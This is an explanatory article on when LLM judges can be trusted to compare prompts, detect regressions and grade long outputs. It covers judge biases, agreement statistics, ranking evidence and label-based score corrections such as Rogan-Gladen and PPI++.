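# When LLM judges can be trusted to compare prompts, detect regressions and grade long answers

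## What an LLM judge does and what developers ask of it

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score an AI system's output or to choose between two outputs. Its prompt contains the user's request, the output or outputs to assess, and instructions for assessing them. It returns a verdict, usually with a short explanation. Developers use LLM judges because much of what language models write has no answer key. A good reply to an angry customer, for example, can take many forms, and having people mark every reply is slow and expensive. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of teams that build AI agents, found that 52 percent used LLM judges, 74 percent used human review, and 42 percent used fixed rules in code. Many teams used more than one method, and 39 percent combined an LLM judge with human review.

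Few people dispute that LLM judges make mistakes, some of them systematic, but they disagree about when to trust a judge's comparisons. Some consider a controlled comparison of two systems under the same judge good enough for everyday development, while others wouldn't trust any judged comparison until someone has checked the judge against human labels.

### What needs no judge

Code can check some things more cheaply and reliably than any judge. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a support agent that handles a refund for a frustrated customer. The eval tests the whole agent, meaning the model, its prompt and the surrounding software. A script can check the database to see whether the refund went through and the ticket is marked as resolved. It can also confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and finished within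 ten turns. An LLM judge then assesses whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and followed the refund policy it had looked up.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) recommends code checks for structured output, such as JSON (a standard data format) or program code, and rubric-based human marking or an LLM judge for open prose. A vague requirement often includes some parts that code can check and others that need a human or an LLM judge. For a support chatbot, "helpful" might mean answering within five seconds, offering a next step the customer can act on and avoiding jargon. A timer can check the first of these. Code checks can also be wrong. Anthropic describes a benchmark script that rejected the answer "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After researchers fixed this and several other problems in the test, the model's score rose from 42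 to 95 percent.

### Judging formats

Take a customer whose headset stopped working after 40 days and who wants a refund. The shop accepts ordinary returns for 30 days but covers defects for 90. In pointwise scoring the judge sees one reply and gives it a score or a pass/fail verdict. A minimal prompt might read:

> Below are a customer's message, the shop's returns policy and a support reply. Rate the reply from 1 to 10 for accuracy and helpfulness. Explain the rating in two sentences, then give the number alone on the last line.

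In pairwise comparison the judge sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one or calls a tie:

> Below are a customer's message, the shop's returns policy and two support replies, A and B. Which reply serves the customer better? Give a brief reason, then end with one word: A, B or tie.

A rubric replaces the general question with written criteria, which the developer fixes before judging starts:

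> Mark each statement about the reply yes, no or unknown. (1) It tells the customer that the policy covers defects for 90 days. (2) It explains how to claim the refund. (3) It promises nothing beyond the policy. (4) It acknowledges the customer's trouble.

Rubrics work with either format, since a pairwise judge can use the same criteria to compare answers. Anthropic recommends letting the judge answer "unknown" instead of guessing when it lacks information. It also recommends using a separate judge call for each dimension of quality.

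A developer can also put a reference answer in the judge's prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that this helped with grading mathematics, where the answers under review could mislead a judge even on problems it could solve. In 20 trials on ten math questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times with a plain prompt. It did so three times when the prompt included a solution it had worked out beforehand, without seeing the answers.

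Pairwise comparison shows which of two replies the judge prefers, but not how good either one is. If both replies wrongly tell the headset owner that the 30-day limit rules out a refund, the judge may still pick the more courteous one, so a win rate of 60 percent doesn't show how many customers got a correct answer. Pointwise scoring does rate how good each reply is, but on a scale that depends on the judge, so a 7 from one model may not match a 7 from another. Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes, and warned that pointwise scoring may miss small differences.

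A developer can compare two systems by subtracting one's average pointwise score from the other's. But no number of pairwise wins shows that the winner is good enough to release, unless the developer already knows the loser's quality. Pairwise comparison can also require more judging. Scoring ten versions of a system pointwise takes ten rounds, while comparing every pair takes 45.

### Three uses

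The first use is choosing between prompt variants, which are versions of a system that differ only in their instructions. Intuition is a poor guide to which variant works better. Commey tried several prompts on two small open models, with 30 test cases per task. Stricter instructions about output format improved data extraction for both models. But on a task that required answers to be based on sources and cite them, one model passed 26 of 30 cases before he appended generic rules to the user prompt and 9 after.

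Developers also use judges to detect a regression, a loss of quality caused by a change to the system, such as a new model or prompt. Anthropic advises keeping a set of tasks that the system already handles, with a pass rate near 100 percent, and treating any decline as a sign that something broke. The judge grades each answer pointwise, but the developer compares today's score with an earlier one, so the judge has to stay the same between runs.

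Grading long outputs, such as research reports, is the hardest of the three tasks. No simple test marks a report right or wrong, and the standard depends on the report's purpose, since a market scan and a scientific review need different things. Experts may also disagree about whether a synthesis is comprehensive. Developers often want to know how good an output is, and some want more than a score. One practitioner interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how product teams evaluate, found LLM judges most useful when they gave examples of where an output was strong or weak.

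### Known errors

Four kinds of error recur in studies of LLM judges:

- **Order effect.** A judge may favour an output because of where it appears in the prompt, so that swapping the two outputs changes the verdict.
- **Preference for length.** Judges may reward longer answers regardless of content, though the direction varies: Soumik, in *Judging the Judges*, found three models that leaned towards longer answers, one that was roughly neutral and one that leaned towards shorter ones.
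- **Self-preference.** A judge may favour its own outputs, or those of related models, beyond what their quality warrants.
- **Run-to-run noise.** The same judge can return different verdicts on the same input: when Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, ran five judges three times each on about 500 pairs of answers, the share of pairs with three identical verdicts ranged from 81 to 100 percent.

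Self-preference is the hardest of these to measure. A judge's preference for its own answers may be a bias, or it may reflect better output from a more capable model, as Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* Arena, a company that collects users' votes between anonymous models, reported in September 2026 that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70 percent more often than humans do. That gap alone does not show whether the judges or the voters are right.

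Repeating a judgment averages out random noise but does not remove systematic bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found that the most repeatable one, Qwen 3 8B, also had the strongest order effect.

### How well judges agree with people

Much of the method's standing comes from a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues, which introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, from creative writing to mathematics. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. When GPT-4 compared answers in pairs, it agreed with the human votes 85 percent of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81 percent of the time. Zheng and colleagues concluded that LLM judges were a scalable way to approximate human preferences.

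Those percentages exclude ties, including cases in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, which leaves only 859 of 1,343 votes. With all votes counted, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66 percent of the time, and humans agreed with one another 63 percent of the time. GPT-4 still did about as well as a second person, but that standard is much lower when ties count. Agreement also rose with the gap in performance between the two models being compared, from about 70 percent for close pairs to nearly 100 percent for lopsided ones. Prompt variants of a single product usually resemble the close pairs.

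Raw agreement has another weakness, which is that some of it happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which two judges would agree if each gave its usual mix of verdicts at random. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of AI research agents, two LLM judges each marked the same 9,874 checklist items pass or fail and agreed on 9,159 of them, or 92.8 percent. But one judge passed 82 percent of items and the other 88 percent, so random marking at those rates would produce agreement on about 74 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.928 − 0.744) / (1 − 0.744), or about 0.72. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) follows a convention that calls values from 0.2 to 0.4 "fair", from 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate" and from 0.6 up "substantial".

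Kappa also makes the MT-Bench result look weaker, but chance explains only part of the drop. Norman and colleagues report that a judge with 85 percent agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance. They assume three possible verdicts and chance agreement of about one third, which would give a kappa near 0.78. Their 85 percent excludes items that humans called ties, whereas the kappa appears to include them. On the same assumption, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 65 percent, very close to what Zheng and colleagues found with ties counted.

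All these figures describe verdict-level agreement, which is agreement with humans on single outputs or pairs. A developer choosing between two systems needs system-level agreement, which is agreement on which system is better overall, and the two can differ. Suppose people would prefer system A's reply on 600 of 1,000 customer questions and system B's on the other 400, and a judge gets 30 percent of the verdicts wrong in each group. The judge correctly picks A on 420 questions and mistakenly picks it on another 120, so A wins 540 to 460. The judge still picks the right system despite making 300 mistakes, but A's lead shrinks from 200 questions to 80.

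That favorable result depends on where the mistakes fall. If the judge again makes 300 mistakes, but 240 are on questions A should have won and 60 are on questions B should have won, A's total drops to 420 and B wins, even though verdict-level agreement is still 70 percent.

With more than two systems, the system-level question is how to rank them. The Bradley-Terry model is a common way to build a ranking from pairwise verdicts. It gives each system a strength, and a system's chance of beating a rival is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. A system of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. Developers find the strengths that best fit the recorded wins, then sort the systems by strength. The method can rank two systems that were never compared directly, as long as a chain of other comparisons links them.

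Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings match. It is the share of system pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so a tau of 0.89 means the rankings disagree on two pairs, and a tau of 0.17 means they disagree on 15.

Both of those values come from Han and Kim, who had five LLM judges re-judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which users had already voted. Every judge had low agreement with the users on individual verdicts, with a median kappa of 0.22. Part of the disagreement comes from how it was measured, since each pair had only one user's vote, and Han and Kim had removed the pairs that users called ties, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement. The judges' rankings of the nine systems varied far more. Two judges with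 kappas of 0.27 and 0.30 ranked the systems almost exactly as the voters did, while a third, with a kappa of 0.05, produced the ranking that differed on 15 pairs of systems.

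## The case for trusting controlled comparisons

A developer who has rewritten a support bot's prompt usually wants to know whether the new version beats the old one. The case for trusting LLM judges in everyday development starts from the fact that the developer can answer this without knowing how good either version is. If a judge passes too many bad replies, its pass rate isn't a reliable measure of how many customers got a good answer. But if it is equally lenient with both versions, most of that error cancels out when the developer subtracts one score from the other.

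Random mistakes matter less as verdicts accumulate. Suppose a judge picks the better system's reply on only 55 percent of questions. If its mistakes are independent, a majority vote over 25 questions favours the better system about 69 percent of the time. Over 401 questions, the figure is about 98 percent.

*LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) works out when this reasoning is sound. It assumes an unlimited supply of test questions, so that only the judge's errors could make a ranking wrong. With pass/fail verdicts, one judge is enough to recover the true order of the systems if it does better than chance and has the same error rates for every system, even if those rates are unknown. Self-preference breaks the second condition, but the true order can still be recovered if at least two judges score at least four systems and each judge has the same error rates for every system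 except itself.

The guarantee fails for scales with three or more levels, even when the judge treats every system alike. Suppose replies can be poor (1), fair (2) or good (3), and a judge marks 90 percent of fair replies as good but makes no other mistakes. System A always writes fair replies, so its true average is 2. System B writes good replies 60 percent of the time and poor ones otherwise, so its true average is 2.2. The judge gives A an average of 2.9 and B an average of 2.2, which reverses their order. Vossler and colleagues take this result as formal support for the common advice to prefer pass/fail verdicts. They also reanalysed five benchmarks under different assumptions about judge quality. The rankings were stable on some, including a set of graduate-level science questions, but not on a set of hard mathematics problems.

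### Evidence from system rankings

In practice no judge has exactly equal error rates for every system, so the argument depends on how well real judges rank real systems. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) had 48 judges score every answer from 63 systems to 500 prompts. Ten language models, each prompted in four ways, made up 40 of the judges. The other eight were reward models, which are trained to output a single number for the quality of a response. Gera and colleagues then compared the judges' rankings with one based on about 300,000 user votes from Arena.

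The best judge reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83, meaning it disagreed with the voters on the order of about one in twelve pairs of systems. The tenth-best model reached 0.78. These figures slightly overstate how well the method works, because they use each model's most successful combination of prompt and averaging rule. Averages for the four prompting styles ranged from 0.68 to 0.75. The voters and judges also saw different prompts, although the judges' 500 prompts were designed to resemble the voters' requests.

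Judges that were better at comparing individual pairs of answers were not always better at ranking systems. Gera and colleagues attribute this partly to errors that fell unevenly across systems. Most of their judges overrated the model Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. They underrated an early version of GPT-4, which voters ranked 27th and the judges gave a median rank of 38. Judges whose errors varied more from system to system tended to produce worse rankings (a correlation of −0.56).

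Many judges also exaggerated the gap between strong and weak systems. When voters preferred the stronger system about 80 percent of the time, one large Llama model tended to prefer it more than 90 percent of the time. This error misleads anyone who wants the true win rate, but it helps someone who only wants to know which system is better, because a wider gap can be detected with fewer test cases.

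User votes partly reflect taste, so agreement with them doesn't show that a judge rewards correct answers. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, instead used questions with known answers from five benchmarks, ranging from school mathematics to graduate-level science. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out a reply. A judge then saw two models' replies without the correct answer and chose the one it was more confident was right. Remeli and Hardt fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking to these verdicts and compared it with the ranking by accuracy, using 10 to 27 models per benchmark.

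When gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, compared two replies at a time, only 6 to 9 percent of model pairs were ranked in the wrong order on four of the five benchmarks. The figure was 20 percent on the fifth, SimpleQA, which consists of short factual questions. The judge could answer 4.9 percent of those questions itself. When it instead marked each reply right or wrong, 38 percent of pairs were in the wrong order.

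Remeli and Hardt ran both methods with five judges. The table gives the average Kendall's tau with the accuracy ranking across the five benchmarks.

| Judge | Pairwise comparison | Marking each answer right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| o3 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| phi-4 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Pairwise comparison protected against a bad choice of judge but gave the strongest judge no advantage. The two weakest judges also show how much a ranking depends on which models the judge's mistakes affect. On SimpleQA, gemma-3-27b-it accepted 91 percent of attempted answers, most of them wrongly. Its marks still produced a fairly good ranking (a tau of 0.67) because its few rejections were mainly of answers from the least accurate models. Phi-4 marked 77 percent of "I don't know" replies as incorrect. This lowered the rank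 of models that admitted ignorance, and the resulting ranking was closer to the reverse of the true ranking than to the true ranking itself (a tau of −0.48).

A judge can rank models even on questions it can't answer. In about 58 percent of the comparisons, both replies were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not decide the verdict. Yet a ranking from those comparisons alone still had a tau of 0.68. This is partly because less accurate models tended to show more of what Remeli and Hardt call echo, a fault in which a model reaches its final answer and then keeps repeating itself. When the researchers added echo to one of two replies that had none, the share of verdicts favouring that reply fell from 65 to 29 percent. The effect almost disappeared when one reply was right and the other wrong.

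So the judge was partly ranking models by their repetition, which happened to accompany inaccuracy. This works as long as the two occur together, but a prompt change that stopped the repetition without correcting any answers would probably win too. Remeli and Hardt also leave open whether their result extends to tasks without a known answer, where developers most need a judge.

Comparing systems doesn't always require showing the judge two outputs at once. In JuStRank, scoring answers one at a time gave better rankings on average than asking whether each answer beat that of a fixed reference model. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) found direct comparison more efficient when two judges assessed six candidate replies to each of 300 situations. Comparing replies in both orders took about 1.6 judge calls per reply to reach a reliability of 0.8, while scoring them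 separately took about seven. But when the judges scored overall quality, their separate scores already agreed fairly well, particularly on replies from different versions of the model. The better format seems to depend on what the judge is assessing.

### Where the disagreements fall

LLM judges rank texts better than their many mistakes on single outputs would suggest. Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that most of these mistakes occur where they do little harm. A judge that wavers between two equally strong texts is behaving as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, but a verdict against a much stronger text suggests a real error. Reversing a verdict changes its log-likelihood by the difference between the logarithms of the two texts' strengths, which is zero when the texts are equally strong.

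Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with human verdicts on exactly 60 percent of pairs and differed only in which pairs they judged differently from humans. Rankings became much less accurate as the disagreements moved from closely matched pairs to lopsided ones.

They then tested six small models on 200 school reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding and 200 student essays with human grades. Each model judged every pair in both orders. Gemma 3 4B, the least consistent, chose the same passage both times on only 22 percent of pairs, while GPT-5.4 nano did so on 78 percent. Yet their rankings matched the teachers' ranking about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Across the 12 combinations of model and text collection, consistency on the most lopsided quarter of pairs predicted ranking accuracy well (a correlation of 0.90). Consistency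 over all pairs predicted it less well (0.56), and with only 12 data points that correlation could be chance.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study, also found more agreement on rankings than on exact scores. Three people and three LLM judges assessed model outputs on European Court of Human Rights cases under three experimental settings. The people's exact scores barely agreed beyond chance, with coefficients of 0.09 to 0.14, but all three people and all three judges ranked the settings in the same order. This is modest evidence, because three settings can be ranked in only six ways. The study warns against using an LLM judge as a drop-in replacement for people, since the judges agreed with one another more than the people did and seemed to share a pattern of their own.

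The pattern is not universal, as Han and Kim's widely varying rankings of nine chatbots have already shown. It is also hard to apply to prompt variants. A mistake about two nearly equal systems hardly changes a ranking of 63, but a developer with two prompt variants has only one pair, probably a close one. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs matter more when the systems are well matched. Remeli and Hardt left out models within one percentage point of each other in accuracy. When they put such models back on one benchmark, tau fell only from 0.85 to 0.82, but that ranking covered 41 models, most of them far apart. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) object more generally that researchers validate judges in settings quite unlike model development, and call for tests on systems closer in capability.

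When a team makes a single choice between two nearly equal prompts, picking the wrong one does little harm, which is a good defense of judged comparisons. The defense is weaker when a team accepts dozens of small changes in a row, because a judge that consistently favors longer replies, for example, could push every change in the same direction.

### What developers do in practice

Anthropic's January 2026 guidance is close to this view. It recommends a set of regression tasks and a capability suite of tasks that the agent mostly fails at first, so that scores can rise as the agent improves. Tasks move into the regression set once the agent passes them reliably.

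Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. A set of that size can detect large effects: with 40 separate tasks per version, a rise in the pass rate from 50 to 80 percent is about three times the standard error of the difference. A rise from 50 to 55 percent is only about half the standard error, so a mature product needs many more tasks to detect the small improvements that remain.

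The guidance also recommends criteria clear enough that two experts working separately would reach the same verdict, because vague rubrics produce inconsistent judgments. It recommends that developers read the transcripts behind the scores, since a failed task may be the fault of the test rather than the agent.

One example is Descript, a company whose agent helps people edit video. Descript defined a successful edit by three rules: don't break things, do what the user asked, and do it well. Its staff first graded the results by hand, then moved to LLM judges, with criteria written by the product team and periodic checks against human grades. They now run separate test suites for quality and for regressions. According to an Anthropic case study, Descript compared leading models on more than 100 test cases from real user requests. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 13 to 23 percent ahead on following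 the user's intent, though Anthropic sells that model and had reason to publicise the result. Two Descript employees, Zhu and Arasanipalai (2026), said in their talk *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* that assessing a model change takes under six hours. Speed is much of the appeal of LLM judges, but it doesn't show that their verdicts are right.

Developers still need human labels. Anthropic advises them to calibrate a judge closely against human experts before relying on it, and only then to reduce human review to occasional checks. For research agents, whose reports are harder to grade, it recommends frequent calibration. The delivery company DoorDash also says it calibrates its judge against human reviewers. The two sides disagree mainly about how many labels a developer needs and when. Those who trust controlled comparisons think a modest number at the start and periodic checks afterwards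 are enough, and that the judge can handle the routine comparisons in between.

### The conditions

This trust extends only to controlled comparisons. The same judge has to assess both systems, with its model version and settings unchanged, because a constant error cancels out only if it is the same for both. Both systems also have to answer the same inputs, or a prompt could score worse just because its questions were harder. In a pairwise comparison, the judge should assess each pair in both orders, so that neither system gains from being shown first or second.

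The rubric and the rest of the judge's instructions also have to stay fixed. In JuStRank, the way the researchers prompted a judge affected its ranking nearly as much as the choice of model did. The last condition is held-out data, meaning test inputs that played no part in writing or choosing the prompts. Without it, a prompt may win only because its author tuned it to the test questions.

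## The case for requiring human labels

An LLM judge always returns a verdict, but the verdict doesn't show how often the judge is wrong. People who would require human labels think the only way to measure that error is to have people mark some of the same outputs, on the task at hand, and count the judge's mistakes. Using the same judge, rubric and inputs for two systems makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show whether the judge makes the same mistakes on both.

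### Why a raw pass rate misleads

Two numbers describe a judge that gives pass/fail verdicts. Its sensitivity, q1, is the share of good outputs that it passes, and its specificity, q0, is the share of bad outputs that it fails. Let θ be the true pass rate, meaning the share of outputs that people would pass. The judge correctly passes a share q1 of the good outputs and wrongly passes a share 1 − q0 of the bad ones, so the pass rate it reports is:

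p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge that passes 90 percent of good answers (a sensitivity of 0.9) and fails 70 percent of bad ones (a specificity of 0.7). If half of a support bot's replies are good, this judge passes 60 percent of all the replies, of which 45 points are good replies and 15 are bad ones. A bot with a true pass rate of 20 percent scores 42 percent, one with a true rate of 95 percent scores 87 percent, and a perfect bot scores 90 percent. The score is too high for any bot with a true rate below 75 percent and too low for any bot above it.

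Rearranging the same formula gives p = (1 − q0) + J·θ, where J is Youden's J, or sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Here J is 0.6, so a ten-point improvement in the bot raises its score by only six points. That shrinkage doesn't matter if the only question is which of two bots is better, provided the judge's error rates are the same for both.

Without labels, though, a developer doesn't know the judge's error rates. Suppose the score is 78 percent. With the sensitivity and specificity above, the true pass rate is 80 percent. If they are 0.95 and 0.5, it is 62 percent, and if they are 0.8 and 0.9, it is 97 percent. Judging more replies makes the 78 percent more precise but doesn't help the developer tell which of these three pass rates is right.

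### Why high agreement is not enough

A useless judge can have a high rate of agreement with people, which is the figure developers often use to justify a judge. Suppose people would pass 95 percent of a bot's replies, and a judge fails 5 percent of them at random. The judge agrees with people 90.5 percent of the time, but its kappa is 0.

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out how much error a given agreement rate allows. A judge that agrees with people 85 percent of the time can overstate or understate a system's pass rate by up to 15 points. When comparing two systems, the judge could in the worst case overstate one pass rate and understate the other, so only a true gap of more than 30 points would guarantee the right order. Real judges usually do much better than this, as the JuStRank rankings showed, but the agreement rate alone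 doesn't guarantee that they will.

A judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose it grades yes/no answers by comparing them with its own, and every system correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some that the judge gets wrong. Each of those extra correct answers is marked as a mistake because it contradicts the judge, so the best system gets the lowest score. In a more realistic test, Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Those answers were 79 percent accurate, but they ranked ten leading models in a very different order from the true one. Pairwise comparison may partly avoid this problem, since Remeli and Hardt's judge ranked models fairly well on questions it mostly couldn't answer.

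Norman and colleagues measured how far raw agreement overstates the quality of 21 judges. On RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs of good and bad responses, agreement exceeded kappa by about 10 points on average. On JudgeBench, 350 harder items with objectively correct labels, the average gap was about 24 points. GPT-4o agreed with 67 percent of the JudgeBench labels, but its kappa was only 0.31, and much of this gap is agreement by chance.

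Their more useful finding for a developer is that a judge's performance on one benchmark poorly predicted its performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but one of the lowest on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranked 17th on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. The judges' kappas were close together on MT-Bench, from 0.38 to 0.51, but ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited extended reasoning in the models that offer it, so the figures may understate how well some of those models can judge.

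They recommend that anyone deploying a judge report kappa, test both orders, repeat the runs at least three times and use at least two benchmarks of different kinds. On the second view, this isn't enough, because doing well on two public benchmarks doesn't show that a judge can apply a particular shop's returns policy.

### Correcting a score with 100 labels

Human labels can also correct a judge's score. Suppose a judge has marked 2,000 of a bot's replies and passed 69 percent. People then mark a calibration set of another 100 replies, chosen at random from the same traffic, and the judge marks those too.

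| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| People fail | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The **Rogan-Gladen correction**, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests, solves the pass-rate formula for θ. In this table sensitivity is 54/60, or 0.9, and specificity is 28/40, or 0.7. The corrected pass rate is:

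θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1) = (0.69 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.65

**Prediction-powered inference (PPI)** corrects the judge's pass rate using only its net error, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. On the labelled replies, the judge passed 66 percent and people passed 60 percent, so the judge's rate was six points too high. Subtracting six points from the judge's 69 percent pass rate gives an estimate of 63 percent.

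**PPI++**, a refinement by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, starts from the people's own figure of 60 percent and uses the judge to adjust it:

θ = 0.60 + λ(0.69 − 0.66)

The judge passed more of the 2,000 unlabelled replies than of the 100 labelled ones, which suggests that the labelled sample was slightly worse than average. The weight λ sets how far to adjust for this. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track people's:

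λ = covariance of the two sets of verdicts / [(1 + 100/2,000) × variance of the judge's verdicts]

The covariance is 0.54 − 0.60 × 0.66, or 0.144, and the variance is 0.66 × 0.34, or about 0.224. This makes λ about 0.61 and the corrected pass rate about 62 percent.

| Method | Estimated pass rate | Approximate 95 percent margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 69% | ±2 points |
| 100 labels alone | 60% | ±10 points |
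| Rogan-Gladen | 65% | ±12 points |
| PPI | 63% | ±8 points |
| PPI++ | 62% | ±8 points |

The judge's own margin is the narrowest, but it accounts only for the number of replies, not the judge's mistakes. PPI++ is somewhat more precise than the labels alone (±7.6 points against ±9.6), while Rogan-Gladen is less precise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance.

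### When the corrections become unstable

The Rogan-Gladen correction divides by Youden's J, so its margin of error grows quickly as the judge gets worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends checking J before trusting any correction. When Mistral Large marked Gemma 3 12B's answers to a set of biology questions, its J was only 0.09, with a confidence interval that included zero. Dividing by 0.09 turns a one-point error in the judge's pass rate into an error of about 11 points.

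Chen and colleagues tested the corrections on Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. They had two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, predict the votes and used a random tenth of the votes for calibration. The judges' J values ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the interval around the uncorrected score missed the true win rate in all 1,000 random splits of the data. Rogan-Gladen's 90 percent intervals always contained the true win rate, but they were 76 to 96 points wide, so they ruled out few possible win rates.

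The PPI++ intervals were much better, at 27 to 30 points wide. But each calibration set had only 41 to 49 votes, and a standard interval from that many votes alone would be narrower, at about 23 to 26 points, so the judges seem to have added nothing in this test.

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that with few labels PPI++ can do worse than the labels alone, because it has to estimate λ from the same small sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote that PPI++ always improves on the labels alone, but their proof applies only as the number of labels becomes large. For normally distributed scores, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between the judge's scores and people's is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. Mani and colleagues suggest this kind of threshold as a rule of thumb for other data. The correlation has to exceed 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.10 with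 100. A judge with a J of 0.14 has a correlation of about 0.14 on an evenly matched pair, so it needs more than 50 labels to improve on the labels alone.

PPI++ can also overstate the precision of its estimates. On protein data with 20 labels, its intervals contained the true value only 87 percent of the time, less often than intervals from the labels alone. The remedy is to choose λ on one half of the labels and make the estimate on the other half, then swap the halves and average the results.

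An old calibration set causes a different problem. Suppose the developer improves the bot's true pass rate to 80 percent but keeps the 100 labels from the earlier version. The judge now passes 78 percent of replies. Rogan-Gladen still gives the correct 80 percent. PPI subtracts the same six points as before and gives 72 percent, and PPI++ gives about 67 percent. PPI and PPI++ fail because the judge's net error changes with the bot's quality. The judge overstates a 60 percent pass rate by six points and understates an 80 percent pass rate by two. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations and prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason. Rogan-Gladen works only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same for the new version, and Fiedler shows that a corrected comparison can favour the wrong system when they don't.

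### Whether the judge adds anything to the labels

A developer who has paid for labels could estimate the pass rate by averaging them, without using a judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when a judge with the Rogan-Gladen correction is more precise than that average, assuming the judge can grade an unlimited number of outputs. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 0.85, even in the most favourable case, when the true pass rate is 50 percent. If both are 0.9, the corrected judge is more precise only when the true pass rate is between 17 and 83 percent, which excludes a mature product that passes 95 percent of its tests.

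They then estimated the sensitivity and specificity of seven current judges on Arena votes involving Alpaca-13B, an older model. None was good enough to improve on using the labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. Each label was one user's vote, and users often disagree, so even an excellent judge would have failed to predict many of them. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

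PPI++ can get some benefit from weaker judges, but Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on any unbiased correction that uses pass/fail verdicts and randomly chosen labels. The judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between its verdicts and people's, no matter how many verdicts it gives. In the worked example, ρ² is about 0.39, so 100 labels combined with the judge's verdicts are equivalent to at most about 163 labels alone.

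They also prove that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the system succeeds at its task. Such a judge can therefore save at most half the labels. This limit applies to ordinary products as well as to the newest models. For example, if a support bot gets 95 percent of its replies right, a judge that agrees with people on 93 percent of them can't save more than half the labels.

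The savings in their experiments were often smaller. They used GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench and several models' answers to MMLU, and the judge doubled the effective number of labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a pass/fail verdict helped a little. These were 2024 models, but the proof doesn't depend on the models used. Larger savings are possible where judging an answer is much easier than producing it, or where there is enough data to train a specialised judge.

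### A judge trained on human votes

Arena has that much data. In July 2026 Arena described AutoEval, which gives a new model a provisional score before enough users have voted on it. AutoEval is a reward model trained on millions of users' votes, not a prompted LLM judge, and it doesn't follow a rubric or written instructions. It scores a new model in four steps:

1. It samples real prompts and the responses that other models gave to them in live voting.
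2. The new model answers the same prompts.
3. The reward model scores both responses and converts the difference into a probability that users would prefer the new one.
4. Arena combines these simulated votes with the real votes on other models and calculates the new model's score in the usual way.

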